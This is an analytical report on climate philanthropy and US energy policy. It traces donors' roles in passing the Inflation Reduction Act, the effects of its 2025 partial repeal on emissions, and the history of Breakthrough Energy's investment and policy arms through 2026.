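Founders Pledge planned to give at least another $40 million in 2026. Its total since the fund began was $67.5 million at the end of 2025 and $75.9 million on a Founders Pledge page that lists grants up to June. Unless the page was out of date, Founders Pledge was well behind the pace it had planned. The largest of the three latest grants on the page, about $2.5 million, is for defending the EU Emissions Trading System, Europe's cap-and-trade scheme. In 2021 Founders Pledge had warned donors that extra emission cuts in Europe might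 achieve little, because binding targets would deliver them anyway. That reason for not funding work in Europe no longer applied once the targets came under attack.

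## The campaign for the Inflation Reduction Act and its partial repeal

In 2021, when Democrats controlled Congress, Founders Pledge warned that chances to change American policy would shrink after the next midterm elections. Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act (IRA) in August 2022, three months before those elections. It provided about $369 billion for climate and energy over ten years and relied on subsidies instead of a cap on emissions. It was the largest climate law in American history, and donors had paid for a good deal of the research and campaigning behind it. Less than three years later, a Republican Congress repealed many of its most important parts.

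### From carbon prices to subsidies

After the cap-and-trade bill failed in 2010, Democratic leaders largely dropped climate legislation. John Podesta, whose think tank had backed the bill, told The New Republic that the leaders came back in 2011 and said, "It's just too tough."

By the time Democrats tried again, subsidies looked better than carbon prices for several reasons. The slow recovery from the 2008 financial crisis had convinced many of the party's economists that governments should spend more freely. China's lead in batteries and solar panels worried people who cared little about the climate. Subsidies could also win over companies that an emissions cap would have threatened. Phenomenal World (2025) calls these offers "decarbonization bargains," in which utilities and carmakers would get public money and guaranteed markets in return for moving to cleaner products.

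In November 2018, about 200 young people from the Sunrise Movement occupied Nancy Pelosi's office and demanded a climate plan that would create jobs. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a newly elected member of Congress, joined them and called for a Green New Deal. A little over a month later, Senator Chuck Schumer's office hired Adrian Deveny to lead its climate work. Deveny had applied more than a year earlier and heard nothing. The sit-in may have prompted Schumer's office to contact him, but Democrats had also just won the House, which gave Schumer another reason to prepare climate legislation.

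Deveny wanted to use reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass taxes and spending by a simple majority, to avoid the sixty-vote requirement that had helped to stop cap and trade. He and his colleagues spent two years collecting proposals from congressional offices and committees. Reconciliation excludes most regulation but allows both subsidies and a carbon tax. An interviewee in Resources' *Understanding the Inflation Reduction Act* thinks Congress would probably have passed a carbon price if Joe Manchin, the deciding senator, had wanted one.

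People on the left still disagree about how much the Inflation Reduction Act owes to the Green New Deal. According to The Nation, the writer Matt Yglesias argued that it owes the movement "relatively little", since it contains few of the standards and little of the social programme that activists wanted. The Nation replies that activists made large federal investment a priority that Democrats could not drop. *The investment-led approach to climate only works if you actually do it*, published in Yglesias's newsletter Slow Boring, also presents the shift from carbon pricing to investment as a loss. It argues that a carbon price encourages cuts in pollution wherever they are cheap, without requiring the government to choose the technology.

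The innovation-first critics had also called for public investment, though most of the IRA's money was for deployment policy.

### Who paid for the campaign

The Hewlett Foundation paid for the REPEAT Project, a modelling team led by Jesse Jenkins at Princeton that estimated the effects of bills while Congress was considering them. ENR, a construction industry magazine, says the project's analyses became "critical tools for policymakers". The Sloan and Heising-Simons foundations and Bill Gates's private office helped sponsor a National Academies report on cutting emissions, whose authors gave dozens of briefings in Congress.

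Sloan also supported policy research at Tufts University on public "green banks" and federal loan guarantees, and the IRA included both. Inside Philanthropy's *What Was Philanthropy's Role in Passing the Biggest Climate Bill* quotes Kelly Sims Gallagher, who led the work, on her team's policy briefs: "I have no idea if they were influential or not."

Other donors paid for organising. The BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental groups, received money from the Energy Foundation, Hewlett, MacArthur and others. Open Society Foundations and the Packard Foundation each gave Sunrise more than $1 million over several years. They could support its charitable arm without funding its political work. ClimateWorks supported groups that promoted electric vehicles and carbon removal. The Clean Air Task Force and Carbon180, which Founders Pledge had funded in 2020, also worked on technologies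 that the law would subsidise.

Much more money went into advertising. By early December 2021, two political advocacy groups, the League of Conservation Voters (LCV) and Climate Power, had spent $50 million on advertisements supporting climate investment, according to LCV (2021). Climate Power's *Climate and Environment Groups on Track to Spend More Than $20 Million* gives another total for that autumn, but the two can't be added because they include some of the same spending. Gifts to LCV are not tax-deductible, and it can lobby much more freely than a charity.

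The Environmental Defense Fund, a charity, bought some advertisements itself and others through its political arm. EDF (2021) reports $2 million of joint advertising that summer and another $2.4 million in September, including $1 million aimed at West Virginia and Arizona, the states of Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, the two Democratic senators whose votes were most in doubt. LCV and Climate Power's December advertisements supported senators in Arizona, Georgia, Nevada and New Hampshire who already backed the bill and faced elections in 2022. Protecting such senators may be useful, but it is a less direct way to win the last vote the bill needed.

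Former staff of Governor Jay Inslee's 2020 presidential campaign founded Evergreen Action to promote the climate plans they had written for him. Evergreen's *How It Started, How It's Going* reports that the group's followers made 6,377 calls and sent 47,517 letters for the bill. Evergreen lost one of its main proposals, which would have paid utilities to add clean power faster and fined those that didn't.

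### How the deal came back

In November 2021 the House passed Build Back Better, a bill that combined social programmes with about $555 billion for clean energy and climate. No Republican supported it, and Democrats controlled the evenly divided Senate only through the vice president's casting vote, so they needed the vote of Manchin, who represented a coal state and had made money from coal himself. On 19 December he told Fox News that he couldn't support the bill, citing the national debt, inflation and the pandemic.

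Gates had been cultivating Manchin since 2019, when he invited members of the Senate energy committee to a dinner about innovation. In January 2022 he had lunch with Manchin and his wife and suggested that coal workers could build small nuclear plants, including those of TerraPower, which he had founded. Accounting Today's *Bill Gates and the secret push to save Biden's climate bill*, which reprints a Bloomberg story based partly on an interview with Gates, says he also lobbied other senators. Gates acted as a private citizen, so the limits on foundation lobbying didn't apply.

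Negotiations resumed that spring. Administration officials tried to show Manchin how clean energy could benefit West Virginia, and two cabinet members went there to announce a battery factory. But on 13 July the government reported that inflation had reached 9.1 percent, and the next day Manchin rejected the climate and tax provisions. Many lobbyists thought the bill had failed, and the White House prepared to declare a climate emergency instead.

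Some groups thought Manchin could still be persuaded. Fred Krupp of the Environmental Defense Fund warned the White House that emergency action might drive Manchin away. Collin O'Mara of the National Wildlife Federation found economists to assure Manchin that the bill would reduce the deficit without adding to inflation. Senator Chris Coons brought in Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary who had warned early about inflation. Gates called Schumer and urged him to show "infinite plus one patience".

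On 27 July, Schumer and Manchin announced a deal on the bill. The Senate passed it by a single vote in August, and Joe Biden signed it on the 16th.

The timing limits how much the final lobbying can explain. Tooze's *The battle for climate legislation in the US* and Lee's *What to Know in Washington* both date the new secret talks to Monday 18 July, four days after Manchin's refusal. Much of the two-week campaign that advocates later described must therefore have taken place after he had resumed talks. The campaign may still have kept him negotiating, especially the economists' assurances, which answered his public objection.

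### Advocates or senators?

Fortune (2022) reports that O'Mara played a key part in persuading Manchin to resume talks. O'Mara himself said that Manchin heard from a wide range of people. Most of the evidence for Gates's influence comes from Gates, who said he didn't want to take credit. Manchin's office did not respond to Bloomberg, and Schumer's office credited persistence.

Gates got much of what he wanted. The law subsidised nuclear power, carbon capture, hydrogen and cleaner aviation fuel. It also let companies making hydrogen or capturing carbon receive some credits as cash, which helps start-ups that owe no tax. Manchin refused to extend this option widely to wind and solar developers because he wanted to concentrate on newer technologies. Gates had been making a similar argument to him for three years, but Manchin had helped write the Energy Act of 2020 and was already interested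 in carbon capture without Gates's persuasion.

There is better evidence that Manchin's own terms decided the outcome. Months before he rejected Build Back Better, he had signed a private document with Schumer that called for less spending and no "handouts" to people on low incomes. The final law was much closer to those terms. Democrats' overall plan shrank by about three quarters, from $3.5 trillion to $891 billion. They dropped nearly $800 billion for childcare, preschool and home care, but the climate money fell only from $555 billion to $369 billion. Unions and family groups had campaigned for the care programmes too, so a well-supported campaign was not enough without Manchin's agreement.

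The advocates can more plausibly claim to have shaped the bill's contents than to have won Manchin's vote. Democratic leaders had little time to write new policies in July 2022, but they could draw on provisions that senators, researchers and campaigners had worked on for years. Ron Wyden, who chaired the Senate's tax committee, spent those weeks salvaging parts of earlier drafts. Donor-funded research may have improved the design of some of these provisions or made them easier to defend.

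*Philanthropy helped shape the Inflation Reduction Act* (Reifsteck 2023), written for ClimateWorks, goes further, calling philanthropy's role "pivotal" and noting that the law included nearly everything its partners wanted for electric vehicles. As with the Paris Agreement, getting most of what they asked for doesn't show that they influenced the law. Manchin also attached conditions on where companies made the cars and batteries, which initially disqualified many models. Based on interviews with people in the field, Bridgespan's *Winning on Climate Change* lists the IRA among ten successes or signs of progress in which philanthropy played a significant role. Inside Philanthropy is more careful, saying it is hard to know whether the National Wildlife Federation or the BlueGreen Alliance was particularly pivotal when nearly every environmental group was lobbying Manchin.

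### What the law offered

Most of the climate money came as tax credits, which reduce what a company or household owes in tax. A wind or solar developer could choose a production credit, paid for each unit of electricity, or an investment credit, usually worth 30 percent of the plant's cost. From 2025 these credits covered any new power source without greenhouse gas emissions, including nuclear and geothermal plants. To get the full amount, which was five times the basic credit, developers had to pay standard local wages and train apprentices. They could get a bonus for using American materials or building in an "energy community", typically a place that had depended on fossil fuels.

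Other credits paid buyers of electric cars up to $7,500 and subsidised factories making batteries and solar panels. The law also raised 45Q, the carbon capture credit, from $50 to $85 for each ton stored underground. Congress did not cap the total for most of the credits, so the $369 billion was an estimate and the real cost depended on how many people claimed them.

*Emissions and Energy Impacts of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Bistline, Blanford and colleagues, 2023) compared nine independent models. The modeling teams ran each one with and without the law to estimate its effect. They projected that American emissions in 2035 would be 43 to 48 percent below the 2005 level with the law and 27 to 35 percent below without it. The midpoints of these ranges suggest an extra cut of about 14.5 percentage points, or a little under one billion tons a year, based on 2005 emissions of 6.6 billion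 tons.

The estimates depend on how quickly companies can build plants and power lines, and on what each model projects would happen without the law. For instance, the models' projections of electric cars' share of new sales in 2035 ranged from 27 to 59 percent even without it. Bistline and colleagues also put the cost at $27 to $100 per ton of emissions avoided, below most recent estimates of the damage a ton does. None of these estimates accounts for a later Congress repealing the law.

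### What changed in July 2025

Donald Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on 4 July 2025. The National Law Review and EY (2025) give many of the new dates in the table, and Akin's *Significant Cuts to IRA Clean Energy Tax Credits* explains the deadline for wind and solar.

| Credit | Under the 2022 law | After July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New, used and commercial electric vehicles | Through 2032 | Ended 30 September 2025 |
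| Home efficiency and rooftop solar for owners | Into the 2030s | Ended 31 December 2025 |
| Vehicle charging equipment | Through 2032 | Ended 30 June 2026 |
| Wind and solar plants | At least until the early 2030s | Must have begun construction by 4 July 2026, or be running by the end of 2027 |
| Nuclear, geothermal and battery storage | At least until the early 2030s | Full credit for projects begun by the end of 2033 |
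| Clean hydrogen | Projects begun by the end of 2032 | Projects begun by the end of 2027 |
| Clean energy factories | Phased out from 2030 | Mostly kept, but wind components lose the credit after 2027 |
| Carbon capture | Up to $85 a ton stored from a power plant or factory | Kept, with the same rate now available for oil recovery |
| Existing nuclear plants | Through 2032 | Kept |
| Clean fuels, including biofuels | Through 2027 | Extended through 2029 |

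The surviving credits also gained new limits. Hanlon (2025) describes three sets of rules meant to exclude companies and supply chains linked to China and certain other countries. The rules cover who owns a project, whom it pays and where its parts come from. Battery storage kept its credit, for example, but a developer who relies too heavily on Chinese batteries can lose it. The wage rules and the bonus for energy communities remained.

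According to the official summary in EIA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act Assumptions* (2026), Congress also eliminated the penalties for carmakers that break fuel economy standards, so the standards still exist but have little force. Congress reversed an increase in the royalties that companies pay for drilling on federal land and cancelled climate grant money that agencies had not yet committed.

The new administration also blocked money that had already left the government. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had moved $20 billion to Citibank for nonprofits to lend to clean energy projects. The administration had the accounts frozen, alleging fraud, and later ended at least one grant because its priorities had changed. A Justice Department investigation found no evidence of crimes, but the recipients were still in court in late 2025.

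Together, the energy provisions would raise about $499 billion over ten years, according to American Action Forum's *Evaluating the OBBBA's Energy Provisions*. That gave Republicans a strong reason to cut the credits, because they needed to pay for tax cuts elsewhere in the bill.

### Emissions after the rollback

*Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill On The US Energy Transition* (Jenkins, Farbes and Haley, 2025) separates what Congress did from what the administration planned to do alone, such as repealing rules for cars and power plants. The REPEAT Project published it without formal peer review, again with funding from Hewlett. Jenkins also advises several energy companies, including a geothermal firm. However, Rhodium Group, a research firm with its own model, reached similar conclusions in *Taking Stock 2025*. Before the rollback, Rhodium had expected emissions to fall by up to half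 by 2035, according to Legal Planet's *Predictions of IRA's Success Solidify* (2023).

| Policies assumed | Source | Emissions in 2035, compared with 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| No IRA | Bistline and colleagues | 27–35% lower |
| IRA in force | Bistline and colleagues | 43–48% lower |
| All policies of June 2023 | Rhodium, in Legal Planet | 32–51% lower |
| Biden-era laws and rules | Jenkins and colleagues | 40–44% lower |
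| Executive repeal only | Jenkins and colleagues | 32% lower |
| Executive repeal and the 2025 law | Jenkins and colleagues | 25% lower |
| Policies after the 2025 law | Rhodium Group | 26–35% lower |

The latest projections are close to what the nine models had projected without the IRA. The surviving credits may still have an effect, because the later projections also include repealed regulations and much faster growth in electricity demand.

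Jenkins and colleagues estimate that the whole rollback raises emissions in 2035 by 15 to 19 percent of the 2005 level. Congress accounts for 7 of those percentage points and the administration for the other 8 to 12. This split depends partly on the order of counting, and they counted the executive actions first. Still, it suggests that rules a president can undo without Congress were a larger weakness than the tax credits. According to Climate Action Tracker, the EPA rescinded the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health in February 2026. That finding had supported the agency's climate rules, and the EPA used its rescission to repeal emission standards for new vehicles.

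The administration also made the surviving wind and solar credits harder to claim. In August 2025 the Treasury told most developers that spending 5 percent of a project's cost would no longer count as starting construction, so they had to begin physical work. Projects begun since the July 2026 deadline for starting construction must be operating by the end of 2027 to qualify.

Estimates a year after the law passed were slightly less pessimistic. Semafor's *US emissions reductions set to falter on Trump energy policies* reports a Columbia University finding that the 2025 law preserved 74 percent of the new clean energy capacity planned under the IRA. Rhodium Group's *Taking Stock 2026* (2026) projects emissions 27 to 41 percent below 2005 levels by 2040, almost unchanged from the previous year's 26 to 41 percent. The United States is therefore likely to achieve the cuts that the nine-model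 forecast projected for 2035 at least five years late, if at all.

### Why some credits survived

In April 2025, Forum New Economy (2025) predicted that Congress would probably not repeal all the IRA's incentives because so many Republican districts had benefited and members of both parties supported the policy. Congress did not repeal them all, but Republicans did repeal the credits behind much of the clean energy investment announced in their own districts. By May 2025, companies had announced $642 billion of this investment in Republican districts since the IRA passed, compared with $187 billion in Democratic ones.

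Eighteen House Republicans had asked their leaders to keep parts of the law, but all of those still in Congress voted for the repeal. The House passed the final bill by 218 votes to 214, so two Republicans could have stopped it by voting the other way. Investment may have had more effect in the Senate, where senators from Iowa, which gets most of its electricity from wind, joined Lisa Murkowski of Alaska in pressing for gentler terms. The final law gave wind and solar developers an extra year to begin construction. Jenkins and colleagues estimate that the final version left emissions in 2035 about one percentage point lower than the original House bill would have.

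Support for particular technologies explains the results better. Republicans had long backed nuclear power, and many backed carbon capture, while Trump campaigned against wind power and electric cars. The table compares this explanation with the other two. Apart from the results, its entries are rough judgements.

| Credit | Republican support for the technology | Investment in Republican districts | Large companies benefit | Result |
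|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar plants | Weak | Heavy | Yes | Ends early |
| Electric car purchases | Weak | Heavy | Yes | Ended |
| Battery and solar factories | Mixed | Heavy | Yes | Mostly kept |
| Hydrogen | Mixed | Moderate | Yes | Ends early |
| Carbon capture | Fairly strong | Light so far | Yes | Kept and enlarged |
| Nuclear power | Strong | Light so far | Yes | Kept |

Investment helps explain why the factory credit survived, since many of the new plants were in southern states. But it can't explain why Congress ended the credits for buying cars that use those plants' batteries.

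The effect of industry lobbying is harder to test, because every credit in the table had large companies behind it. Lobbying probably helped oil companies, ethanol producers and nuclear operators keep their credits. But a Republican senator may support carbon capture because oil companies do, so we can't fully separate lobbying from party support. Companies did little to defend the law as a whole. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents utilities, praised the IRA in 2022 and then applauded the bill that cut it. Solar manufacturers wanted tariffs on Chinese imports, while the companies that installed panels opposed them. Many large beneficiaries also cared more about defeating climate regulations than about keeping their subsidies.

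The law's designers had also hoped that new jobs would lead voters to defend it, and some evidence suggests that opinions shifted. *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (2026) compares survey responses from places that did and didn't qualify for the energy community bonus, before and after 2023, and then compares Republicans with other residents. Support for renewable energy policies rose among Republicans in the places that qualified. But the survey measures opinions about policy, and a voter can like renewable energy and still vote for a candidate who opposes it.

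Many of the benefits also came too late. By August 2024, companies had delayed or paused 40 percent of the large manufacturing investments they had announced in the law's first year, according to a Financial Times report cited by The New Republic. In a Yale survey in spring 2025, only 35 percent of voters said they had heard "a lot" or "some" about the IRA. Even among voters who supported climate action, 47 percent had heard little or nothing. Theda Skocpol had warned after 2010 that a climate law needed organised public support, and the IRA still did not have enough to protect it.

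Much of the money donors spent after the law passed went to helping people use the law. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Almost a Year After Launch*, several large climate funders planned to spend $180 million over three years through a fund called Invest in Our Future. The fund later reported that 33 grantmakers had given more than $230 million to help nonprofits and communities get federal money (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *On Second Anniversary of Climate Bill, Funders Top Goals to Help Nonprofits*, 2024). The two totals probably overlap. This work could eventually have created local supporters for the law, but it also encouraged communities to rely on federal grants that the next administration could freeze.

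The tax credits for neglected technologies that some donors backed lasted better than those for wind, solar and electric cars. This supports Founders Pledge's case for working with both parties, although the credits that lasted best have so far paid for much less construction. Jenkins and colleagues expect the 2025 law to prevent about 300 gigawatts of wind and solar power from being built by 2035. The extra geothermal and carbon capture plants they expect would replace only a small part of that.

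## Breakthrough Energy's investments and policy work, 2015 to 2026

While Bill Gates was lobbying senators to pass the Inflation Reduction Act, he was also investing in companies that stood to gain from it. He did much of this through Breakthrough Energy, which he and other wealthy investors announced at the Paris climate conference in 2015, the same day governments launched Mission Innovation. Breakthrough Energy grew to include a venture capital firm, a research programme, a fund for first commercial plants and a policy office. Gates funded both technology development and policy advocacy for several years, then closed most of the policy side in 2025.

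### The first clean technology boom

Venture capitalists had already lost money on clean energy. John Doerr, who later served with Gates on the American Energy Innovation Council, said in 2007 that green technology was "bigger than the Internet". *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016) found that venture firms put more than $25 billion into clean technology start-ups from 2006 to 2011 and lost over half of it.

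A typical venture fund lasts ten years. Its managers buy stakes in ten to twenty young companies during the first five years, then spend the next five trying to sell those stakes to larger companies or on the stock market. They expect most of the companies to fail, so the gains from one or two have to cover the losses on the rest. Gaddy and colleagues assume that early investors still own about 12 percent of a company when they sell. An investor who put in $10 million and wants ten times as much back therefore needs the company to be worth more than $830 million.

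More than 90 percent of the clean technology companies that raised their first main round of venture money after 2007 failed to return the original investment. Results depended heavily on what the company made.

| Type of company | Returned to first-round investors per $1 |
|---|---|
| Energy software | About $3.50 |
| Finance for building solar farms and similar projects | $0.25 |
| Other services, such as waste processing | $0.20 |
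| New materials, chemicals and processes | $0.17 |
| New combinations of existing hardware | $0.05 |

Gaddy and colleagues give four reasons why companies based on new science did so badly. The companies needed longer than the three to five years venture investors like to wait. They often had to raise hundreds of millions of dollars for factories while still developing the technology. They sold commodities such as fuel and electricity, for which customers rarely pay extra. And utilities and industrial companies, the most likely buyers, seldom wanted to buy risky start-ups.

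The paper attributes the better results of medical start-ups to this last problem, since drug companies often buy a small firm before its product is ready. But only about 6 percent of the medical start-ups found a buyer, while just under 4 percent of the clean technology ones found a buyer on good terms, which seems a small gap to explain the difference in results.

The study probably makes slow companies look worse than they were. Gaddy and colleagues usually counted a company as worthless if it had gone three years without raising money or finding a buyer, which puts companies that are building factories at a disadvantage. They tracked only ten clean technology companies from 2006. They also left out Tesla, which raised its first round in 2004 and by their estimate returned 26 times the investors' money. Investors' losses were also not always losses for the climate, since solar start-ups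 such as Solyndra failed partly because Chinese factories had made ordinary solar panels so cheap.

Gates and his partners made their pledge months before the study appeared, but they had reached similar conclusions. Breakthrough Energy's *Bio Book* (2024), a guide to the researchers it supports, lists much the same obstacles: the technology needs a lot of capital, carries high risk and takes a long time, and established companies have little reason to try it.

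### Four parts, some of them charitable

| Part | What it paid for | Philanthropy or investment |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough Energy Ventures | Stakes in start-ups | Investment |
| Fellows | Early research and help for founders | Philanthropy |
| Catalyst | First commercial plants | Both |
| Policy office and grants | Its own advocates in the US and Europe, and grants to other groups | Philanthropy |

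Breakthrough Energy Ventures gave its first fund a life of twenty years, twice the usual length. It looks for technologies that could eventually cut emissions by at least 500 million tons a year, or roughly 1 percent of the world's total. Its investors want a profit but will wait longer for it. A tenfold return works out at 58 percent a year over five years and 17 percent over fifteen, so investors who wait can still earn a respectable return if the companies succeed. Ventures had raised more than $3.5 billion across three funds by 2025, according to Latitude Media's *The project finance vacuum left by the Catalyst fund's demise*.

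The Fellows programme applies the same 500-million-ton test to projects that are too early to interest most investors. It pays for research and pairs inventors with people who have sold technology before. Projects it has supported include Aluminio, which is trying to replace over 90 percent of the silver in solar cells with aluminium, and Conduit Tech, which makes software that helps contractors install heat pumps.

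Catalyst, which started in 2021, was meant to finance the first commercial plants to use new technologies. It raised more than $1 billion, or $1.5 billion in some accounts, from philanthropy and companies such as Microsoft and General Motors. Mario Fernandez, who led it, said on a podcast that infrastructure investors want a technology with a long operating record, which a first plant can't offer. Catalyst combined grants with investments that could earn a return, and hoped to bring in a total of $15 billion for clean hydrogen, aviation fuel, steel and other technologies.

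The policy office promoted nearly every kind of zero-carbon energy, including nuclear power, as well as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. This was unusual, because some of the best-known environmental groups oppose new nuclear plants. The office also made grants, and Third Way's energy team relied on them for part of its budget, according to Heatmap's *The Bill Gates Era of Climate Giving Has Ended*.

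### Why Gates wanted all four

A long fund life helps with only the first of the four problems that made the earlier start-ups fail. Catalyst was meant to address the second, the cost of building factories. The third, that clean companies sell commodities, was mainly the policy office's job. Gates calls the extra cost of a clean product over a dirty one the "Green Premium". A subsidy can cover that premium while the manufacturer learns to cut costs, and a government can also create demand by buying the product.

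Gates once told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that philanthropy could start the effort but government policy had to carry it. He also knew how much his companies depended on laws surviving a change of government. In 2023 he told Heatmap that repealing the Inflation Reduction Act would do permanent damage, even if Democrats later restored it, because no one would make a thirty-year investment based on a subsidy that might last only until the next election.

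Breakthrough's advocates campaigned for subsidies that would make Ventures' companies more valuable, so a sceptical legislator could treat the advocates as lobbyists for an investor. The arrangement also had an advantage, because people who run a hydrogen company know more about how a tax credit works in practice than most think tanks do. Given the sums involved, profit probably wasn't Gates's main motive for the advocacy, since he could have invested the money in the companies and left the lobbying to their trade associations.

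### One company that drew on both

Fervo, the geothermal company that ARPA-E had supported, shows how the parts could work together. It drills very deep wells to reach hot rock in places where older geothermal methods would not work. Breakthrough has also backed it. Axios' *Future of Energy* (2026) reports that Catalyst then put $100 million into Fervo's first commercial plant, Cape Station in Utah. The money bought preferred equity, a stake that pays out before ordinary owners receive anything.

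Fervo also benefited from policy, because the tax credits for geothermal plants survived the 2025 repeal. Mother Jones' *Here's one federal clean power program Trump hasn't destroyed yet* (2026) reports that since its stock market listing, Fervo has been making deals with Google to power data centres in Nevada.

It is hard to say how much of this Breakthrough caused. Google and other customers wanted clean power around the clock, and their demand might have attracted another investor to Cape Station, perhaps a year or two later. But most infrastructure investors avoid unproven plants, so the $100 million is more likely to have made a difference than an equal investment in Fervo today.

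Catalyst also backed Heirloom, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. Heirloom has several commercial projects under way but has had a harder time than Fervo. It was among the Catalyst companies that lost federal awards when the Trump administration cancelled billions of dollars of climate technology grants. Fervo can sell its electricity to anyone who needs power, but few customers will pay for carbon removal unless a government or a climate commitment gives them a reason to.

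### The cuts of March 2025

In February 2025 Breakthrough sharply reduced its grants budget. On 11 March it announced in an internal memo that it was closing its US policy team and its European unit and laying off most of the staff who worked on partnerships with other climate groups. The layoffs affected more than three dozen employees. Marshall (2025) reported in *Bill Gates' clean energy group slashes staff* that some staff on the philanthropic side were also laid off. Cipher News, a climate news site that Breakthrough funded, had to look for other donors.

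Breakthrough did not publicly explain the decision. A spokesperson said only that Gates remained "as committed as ever" to clean energy innovation. Unnamed people who knew his thinking told the New York Times (Gelles, 2025) that Gates didn't expect the policy team to have much effect in Washington while Republicans controlled Congress and the White House. They added that the team was one of the largest and most expensive parts of the organisation.

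The political explanation is plausible. Gates had given about $50 million to a group supporting Kamala Harris, which can't have helped his standing with the new administration. But US politics doesn't explain why he also closed the European unit while the European Union was preparing its next long-term budget and rewriting much of its industrial policy. Cost may be a better explanation for the European closure.

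Most of the tax credits for the newer technologies that Breakthrough favoured survived that July, four months after the layoffs. Gates may have been right that his team wasn't needed, or the team's earlier work and the groups it had funded may still have helped. The hydrogen credit fared worse, which was bad for several companies that Breakthrough supports. We can't know whether a working policy office would have saved it, but the House vote was so close that the outcome was hardly settled in March.

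Josh Freed of Third Way told Heatmap that donors often retreat from federal policy when power changes hands in Washington. This habit is harmful if, as Kang's estimates suggest, it is easier to block a proposal than to pass one, because donors who leave after an election they dislike stop funding advocates when defending existing policy may matter most.

### Who paid for the work instead

Founders Pledge regarded Breakthrough as the largest funder of energy innovation policy and feared that the groups around it would fall apart. Founders Pledge gave $3.5 million to keep Breakthrough's policy team together. The money arrived within a month and started the Innovation Initiative, which develops policy and coordinates other advocates. The initiative's members now belong to the Clean Economy Project. Founders Pledge also gave $600,000 through the conservative coalition DEPLOY/US and labelled it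 a "Breakthrough Energy Replacement Grant".

These grants total $4.1 million. If three dozen employees each cost $200,000 a year, which is only a guess, Breakthrough had been spending about $7 million a year on their salaries and overheads, excluding grants to other groups. On that guess, Founders Pledge replaced a little over half of one year's staff costs. Its grant to the EU Climate Innovation Hub also began soon after the layoffs, but Founders Pledge doesn't describe that grant as a replacement.

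A small donor may get unusually good value from such a rescue, since the Innovation Initiative's staff already had contacts, drafts and a shared plan that a new team would need years to build. Founders Pledge writes in its timeline for 2025 that Breakthrough "ceases operations". This overstates what happened, because Ventures, Catalyst and the Fellows programme all continued. Gelles's sources said that Gates would now concentrate on them.

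### Gates's memo and the replies

In October 2025, shortly before the UN climate conference in Brazil, Gates published *Three tough truths about climate*. He argued that climate change is serious but won't destroy civilisation, that temperature is a poor measure of how well people live, and that health and economic growth are the best protection for people in poor countries. He expected 2 to 3 degrees of warming by 2100. He wanted governments to focus less on near-term emission targets and more on reducing the Green Premium to zero.

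Some of his evidence came from the University of Chicago's Climate Impact Lab. When its researchers accounted for the economic growth expected in poor countries, projected deaths from climate change fell by more than half. That is a good reason to care about growth, but it doesn't show that an extra dollar spent on growth saves more lives than an extra dollar spent on clean energy. To compare the two, a donor would need to know how much growth a dollar produces and how many tons of emissions it prevents.

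Gates also wrote that, over ten years, the International Energy Agency had lowered its forecast for the world's annual carbon dioxide emissions in 2040 from 50 billion tons to 30 billion. He gave most of the credit to cheaper solar power, wind power, batteries and electric cars. These are successes for innovation, but much of the progress came from subsidies and Chinese factories, and much of it was under way before Breakthrough existed.

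Worland (2025), writing in Time, called the reaction to the memo a firestorm. Covering Climate Now's *The Bill Gates Memo* is the transcript of a panel of climate scientists who met at short notice to respond to it. Hulme (2025), in *Three Tough Truths About Climate*, was more sympathetic. Hulme, a geographer who had co-written the Hartwell Paper, had long argued that global temperature is a poor target for policy.

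The argument was still going a year later. JawaPos' *Bill Gates Tinjau Ulang Strategi Iklim* (2026), an Indonesian newspaper article based on a Forbes piece, relays the criticism that Gates plays down the danger, and cites the 2022 floods in Pakistan, which affected 33 million people. It also supports his case with an IEA estimate that providing clean cooking throughout Africa would cost $2 billion a year and could cut emissions by up to 540 million tons a year by 2040. A cut that large would pass Breakthrough's own emissions test, mostly with stoves and fuels that already exist.

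Gates published the memo seven months after the March layoffs and still called in it for policies to speed up innovation, so the memo does not explain the layoffs. In January 2026, he warned that markets alone could not solve climate change and asked for more government support, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. The team he closed in 2025 had been making that case in Washington and Europe.

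### Catalyst stops investing

In February 2026 Breakthrough confirmed that Catalyst had stopped making new investments. Fernandez and much of his team had left. Catalyst had backed ten start-ups and spent "high hundreds of millions of dollars". A spokesperson would not say what would happen to the rest of the money. Breakthrough said it was too early to know what its future work on building plants would look like.

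People familiar with Catalyst told Axios that its mixture of philanthropy and investment was hard to run and expand, and that Catalyst had changed direction several times. Their account is plausible because a grant manager wants a plant to teach the industry something, and the plant that does this best may well be a poor investment. Federal cuts added to the difficulty, since companies could no longer count on public grants to cover part of a plant's cost.

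Catalyst is unlikely to reach its $15 billion goal. Its plan implied about $10 from other sources for each dollar of its own, and even at that ratio, $800 million of spending would bring in only $8 billion.

Lara Pierpoint of Prime Coalition, which directs philanthropic money to young climate companies, told Latitude Media that there was no replacement for Catalyst. Her donors had expected other funders to fund their companies' later growth, and some now doubted that they could solve the problem alone. In September 2025 a group of venture firms, including Ventures, had started the All Aboard Coalition to pay for similar projects. It first aimed to raise $300 million, less than a third of what Catalyst had raised.

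### Companies, money and tons

Gates said in October 2025 that Ventures had backed roughly 150 companies, of which 30 or 40 had failed. That failure rate of 20 to 27 percent isn't directly comparable to the first boom's 90 percent, because Gaddy and colleagues counted a company as a failure if it didn't return its investors' money, even if it was still operating. Many of Ventures' companies are young and still spending what they have raised, so it is too early to tell whether patient investors do better.

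Some of Breakthrough's companies are clearly attracting private money. The Breakthrough newsletter *Field Note* reported that the battery recycler Redwood Materials had closed a $425 million funding round (Guidero, 2026). The round shows that other investors think the company has a future, but not that they would have stayed away without Breakthrough or that the company has cut any emissions yet.

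Most of the emission figures for these companies describe what their technology could do if the whole world adopted it. Adding the figures together would overstate the total, because many of the companies aim to cut the same emissions. Gates's memo, for example, lists five that make cleaner cement. If 150 companies each avoided 500 million tons a year, the total would be 75 billion tons, which is more than the world emits. The threshold is still a sensible way to rule out small ideas.

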